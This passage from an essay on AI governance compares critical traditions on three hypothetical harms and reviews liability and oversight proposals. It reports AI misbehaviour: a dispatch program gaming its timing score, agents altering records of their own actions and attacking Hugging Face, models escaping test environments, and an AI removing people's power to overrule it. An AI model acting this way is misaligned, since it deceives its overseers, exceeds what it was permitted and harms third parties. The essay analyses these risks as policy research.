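|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Humanist | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Marxist | No | Yes | Marxists disagree |
| STS | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Technical threat model | Yes | No | No |

### The ambulance service

The dispatch program's behavior is reward hacking in a setting where everybody means well, so the technical threat model predicts it easily. Marxist critics have the least to say about it, because no owner gains from it. They could blame the market economy for keeping the public budget too small, but a service with twice the money that scored its program the same way would have rewarded the same behavior.

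The other traditions explain why nobody stops it. Diane Vaughan's work on NASA suggests how managers could come to treat the villagers' complaints as a known issue. Shannon Vallor would point out that an experienced dispatcher might notice how quiet the villages had become, unless years of automation had left nobody with that experience. Leo's warning against judging everything by efficiency seems to fit a service that counts minutes. But the residents wanted speed, and a score that started the clock when the phone rang would have prevented this trick while still focusing just as much on efficiency.

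Critics can reply that this is an ordinary bug, which an auditor would find by comparing the telephone company's records with the log. That is true here because the program can't alter the company's records. The technical threat model is about systems that could, and some of OpenAI's agents did alter records of their own actions.

### The company with few owners

The positions reverse in the case of the obedient company. The system does what the developer intended, so there is no misalignment for a technical threat model to explain.

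In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick argues that this danger deserves more attention because it can arise without a malfunction or a malicious actor. He borrows from Langdon Winner's study of the tomato harvester, which ruined small growers because it worked well. Butterick thinks AI could do the same to workers in general. People who lost their economic importance would then lose their political importance, and liberal democracy would weaken even if goods became cheaper and most people lived comfortably.

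Part of the mechanism is lost tax revenue. Butterick reports that in 2023 the United States government got 48% of its revenue from income taxes and 36% from payroll taxes. If both fell in proportion to a 30% loss of jobs, the government would lose about a quarter of its revenue just as millions of people needed help. The real loss might be smaller, since investment income is also taxed and investors in AI would be earning more. But the government would then depend on those investors for revenue.

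Butterick represents people who are suing AI companies, and much of his evidence for mass unemployment consists of predictions by chief executives with a product to sell. The link he draws between work and political power is also weaker than he suggests. Pensioners do no paid work but have considerable influence in most democracies because they vote. Butterick observes that economies built on narrow control of one asset haven't tended to become liberal democracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. Institutions that are already strong may survive a change in who produces the wealth.

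Marxists, Leo and STS scholars all foresee this harm, since each objects to a few people setting the terms for everyone else. Vallor's argument can explain why people who have stopped making decisions would be badly prepared to object, but not why so few people own the system.

Many safety researchers also foresee it, but their argument for it is separate from the one about misaligned goals. Grey and Segerie warn that AI owners could turn economic power into political power, and that displaced workers might never find new roles, although workers did after earlier changes in technology.

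### The competing organisations

The best-known account of the last case comes from the technical safety community, but the causes it describes are largely institutional. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control gradually, without a sudden takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises the process they expect. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make business decisions. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture and may exploit people's weaknesses. Politics becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, in which citizens have no real say.

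*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their mechanism as ordinary competition, in which people keep nominal authority but lose effective influence without any single misaligned act. For example, if AI-run firms start with 5% of a market and the ratio of their sales to those of human-run firms rises by 30% a year, they will have 42% of the market after ten years and 91% after twenty. This could happen even if no human-run firm ever changes its policy, because customers buy from whoever is cheaper.

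This harm is also harder to recognise than a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people might stay numerous and prosperous while losing meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. It counts the loss as permanent only if people also lose every realistic way to regain that influence. By that definition, a country has not been permanently disempowered if its citizens could still vote to replace the AI running its ministries with people, though the vote may not help if nobody is left who knows how to run a ministry.

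Blix and Glimmer's version of Marxism comes closest to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because it also describes a process that nobody steers. The *AI and Ethics* critique misses this danger because it holds that a minority is firmly in control, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario even the owners end up following their systems' advice. Vallor's account of how people lose judgement by handing it over to AI fits well, although she gives competition a smaller role. Pope Francis described how technology can come to organise all of life, but Pope Leo insists that people remain free to refuse it, and refusing is expensive for a firm whose rivals don't. Vertesi and colleagues also describe executives with little freedom, but they expect power to collect in the network around AI companies rather than slip out of everyone's control.

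*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a war, a chip shortage or a political revolt might halt. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the worry that its own proposal would speed up disempowerment. It observes that someone must receive the gains from automating work, and that the remedies for many kinds of disempowerment will be political. For example, a government could tax the automated firms and pay the money to citizens. That would keep people fed, but their influence would depend on whether they could still make the government pay.

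*The Veto Variable* challenges the focus on competition. It argues that a single AI system charged with looking after human welfare could reach the same end state without rivals or a misaligned final goal, because it could be rational for such a system to remove people's ability to overrule it. If so, ending competition between firms would not be enough to prevent that outcome.

### Großmann's argument that alignment would not be enough

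The systems in these cases are obedient, which presupposes that alignment has succeeded. Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment and argues that serious dangers would remain even if it succeeded.

Part of Großmann's argument is that people disagree about values and change them over time, so a system has no single fixed standard to meet. AI may also change the standard, which he calls "performative target shift". A companion chatbot might begin as a poor imitation of a friend. If its users gradually came to expect from friendship only what a chatbot offers, it would pass every test of whether it suited their values. Großmann discusses one reply, which is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, so that nobody needs to find the correct values. He finds this more plausible but says it moves the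 difficulty to defining a fair process.

He also argues that nobody can give a general guarantee that a system meets its target. Proving even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, meaning roughly that no known method does it quickly in every case. Such results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that developers may succeed with narrow tasks under restricted conditions. He objects to settling for approximate alignment because rare failures add up at scale. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 50 million times a day, it will fail about 50 times a day. How much that matters depends on the kind of failure, since 50 break-ins would be far worse than 50 rude replies.

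Großmann's claim that alignment "does not compose" bears most on the comparison. It means that well-behaved parts needn't add up to a well-behaved whole. Suppose a planning office normally gets 40 objections a week. Residents' AI assistants then start drafting accurate, polite objections on request, and the office gets 4,000. Every assistant has done what its user wanted, but the office can no longer decide anything. Großmann gives a similar example from policing, in which a program sends more officers to a district, the officers record more crime there, and the program then sends even more officers.

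Großmann's experimental evidence is thinner. In one study he cites, groups of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics, although the underlying models had been trained to follow Anthropic's constitution. He admits that none of the studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The groups might therefore have amplified faults the agents already had.

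Alignment researchers can accept most of this, because a precaution can be necessary without being sufficient. Großmann calls alignment an important form of risk control and wants technical work to complement political and institutional measures. He disagrees with people who would wait for a solution, and quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which says the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development until someone solves alignment. He thinks alignment may never be solved, and in the meantime he wants money to go to making institutions more resilient.

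Institutions may depend on alignment in turn. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) addresses the objection that laws, rather than AI's values, will protect people. It argues that institutions that deter conflict by imposing losses last only while those losses stay large compared with what the AI can produce. If breaking a law brings a fine of 10 and a gain of 4, an AI system that cares only about its net gain will obey, but it will stop obeying once it can gain 40. Laws could still protect people who had lost their bargaining power, but somebody would have to enforce those laws against systems more capable than any human inspector. If the enforcer were another AI system, people would need that system to be aligned.

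### Where the views conflict

Some of these differences are only differences of emphasis, but others would lead a government to do opposite things.

The views conflict over whether machines can act against their makers. The attack on Hugging Face shows that they can in a limited sense, contrary to Arthur Samuel and the *AI and Ethics* critique. It does not show whether a system would resist its makers persistently and for an aim that outlasts a single task.

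The dispute over who has control is partly about timing. A minority could have control now, according to the *AI and Ethics* critique, and still lose it later, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Waiting would then be risky, because today's controllers can make changes that later ones might not be able to make. If Blix and Glimmer are right, the opportunity to make those changes has already passed, at least for anyone acting alone.

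Alignment work may also help the wrong people. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) offers a more exact version of Leo's worry about companies choosing the values. If the rules built into a system coerce its users, the people who chose the rules are coercing them, and the AI is only the means. Whether the rules coerce anyone depends on background conditions, presumably including whether users have another system to turn to. Großmann cites work by Ball and Hackemann, who argue that alignment methods can also serve censorship and manipulation. A developer can use much the same training to stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas or from criticising a president.

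Better alignment therefore makes the ambulance service safer, but it also makes the company with few owners more powerful. Leaving systems hard to steer is a poor way to resolve this conflict, because a public authority couldn't steer them either. A government could instead support alignment research while taking away the owners' power to choose the rules.

Access to capable models divides people in a similar way. Those who fear concentrated power tend to want more people to have them, and Bruce Schneier speaks well of Apertus, Switzerland's public model. Those who fear accidents and misuse want fewer copies, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Großmann cites evidence that people can remove safety training from such models fairly easily. Spreading access would weaken the few owners but add rivals to the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The international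 laboratory that O'Neill and colleagues propose would have the opposite effects, and its success would depend heavily on who governed it.

Leo wants politics to be able to slow AI development, but Schneier does not want it slowed. The cases help explain their disagreement. Extra time would help the ambulance service, because an auditor might find the trick before the program went into use. It would do little about the company with few owners, and might even protect its lead. Schneier worries mostly about who benefits from AI, so he has some reason to prefer taxes and antitrust law to a pause. For competing organisations, slowing everybody at once could give lawmakers and voters time to adapt, but slowing one firm would only send its customers to the others.

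### Agreement on oversight and liability

People who disagree about these critiques can still agree that developers shouldn't judge their own safety. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to United States Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. The letter says that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The consumer and civic groups evidently did not think that endorsing this statement would distract from their usual work.

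They want outsiders for different reasons. Leo wants someone to answer for each decision, Vaughan's work suggests that insiders get used to warning signs, and alignment researchers worry about aims that a hurried developer would miss. They also do not agree completely. Schneier opposes having the government screen the most advanced models, and Vertesi and colleagues suspect that the largest firms will shape whatever rules regulators write for AI products.

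Liability has attracted even more varied support. In July the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a summary of a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced systems strictly liable, meaning liable even without proof of carelessness. The bill would let injured people sue and void contracts that shift a developer's costs onto others. In October Congresswoman Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators of both parties who want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

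Some officials prefer liability because it would let them avoid new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that this law may be too weak and that there are few precedents for deciding who pays when an agent misbehaves. The developer and the customer who deploys a model both shape its behaviour, so each can blame the other.

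The draft SAFE AI Act would settle part of that question by holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They call it the strongest of three bills before Congress on the most advanced models, and it is the only one with a sponsor from each party. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards.

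Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had been careless, and OpenAI might answer that its agents had broken their instructions. Under a rule like the one in the draft, which uses the word "unintended", that answer would help Hugging Face because it would confirm that OpenAI had not intended the attack. The court could order OpenAI to pay without deciding how much the agents' aim and the missing monitors each contributed. Someone who thinks the machine's goal caused the harm and someone who blames the company could therefore both vote for the rule. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Congresswoman Jacobs' office, 2026) quotes Jacobs making both complaints in one sentence, that companies write their own rules and that "their own models break out of test environments".

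A court would still have to establish some difficult facts. If a customer tells a model to win a contract at any cost and it hacks a competitor, the developer will say that the customer effectively asked for it. Großmann's advice to fix intentions beforehand would help here, because a developer that had published what its model must never do would find it harder to redefine its intentions after an accident. He also wants those who deploy agents or give them resources to remain accountable, so he would presumably hold the customer responsible too.

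Besides assigning costs, the draft would, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government's AI testing centre could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. These powers are a rough legal equivalent of Leo's call for politics to be able to slow development. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

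Liability has drawbacks that affect the conflict over access. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could discourage developers from publishing open models and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for whatever a law firm's AI does may prefer to offer legal services itself, where it can monitor the system and keep the profit. A few owners could then control more of the economy, even though the rule was meant to make developers more careful.

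The draft's liability rule also would not cover the harms that obedient systems do. An office worker who lost her job to the company with few owners could not sue over an unintended action, because the system did what the board wanted. Voters who gradually lost their influence to thousands of competing systems would have the same difficulty, and they would have no single developer to sue.
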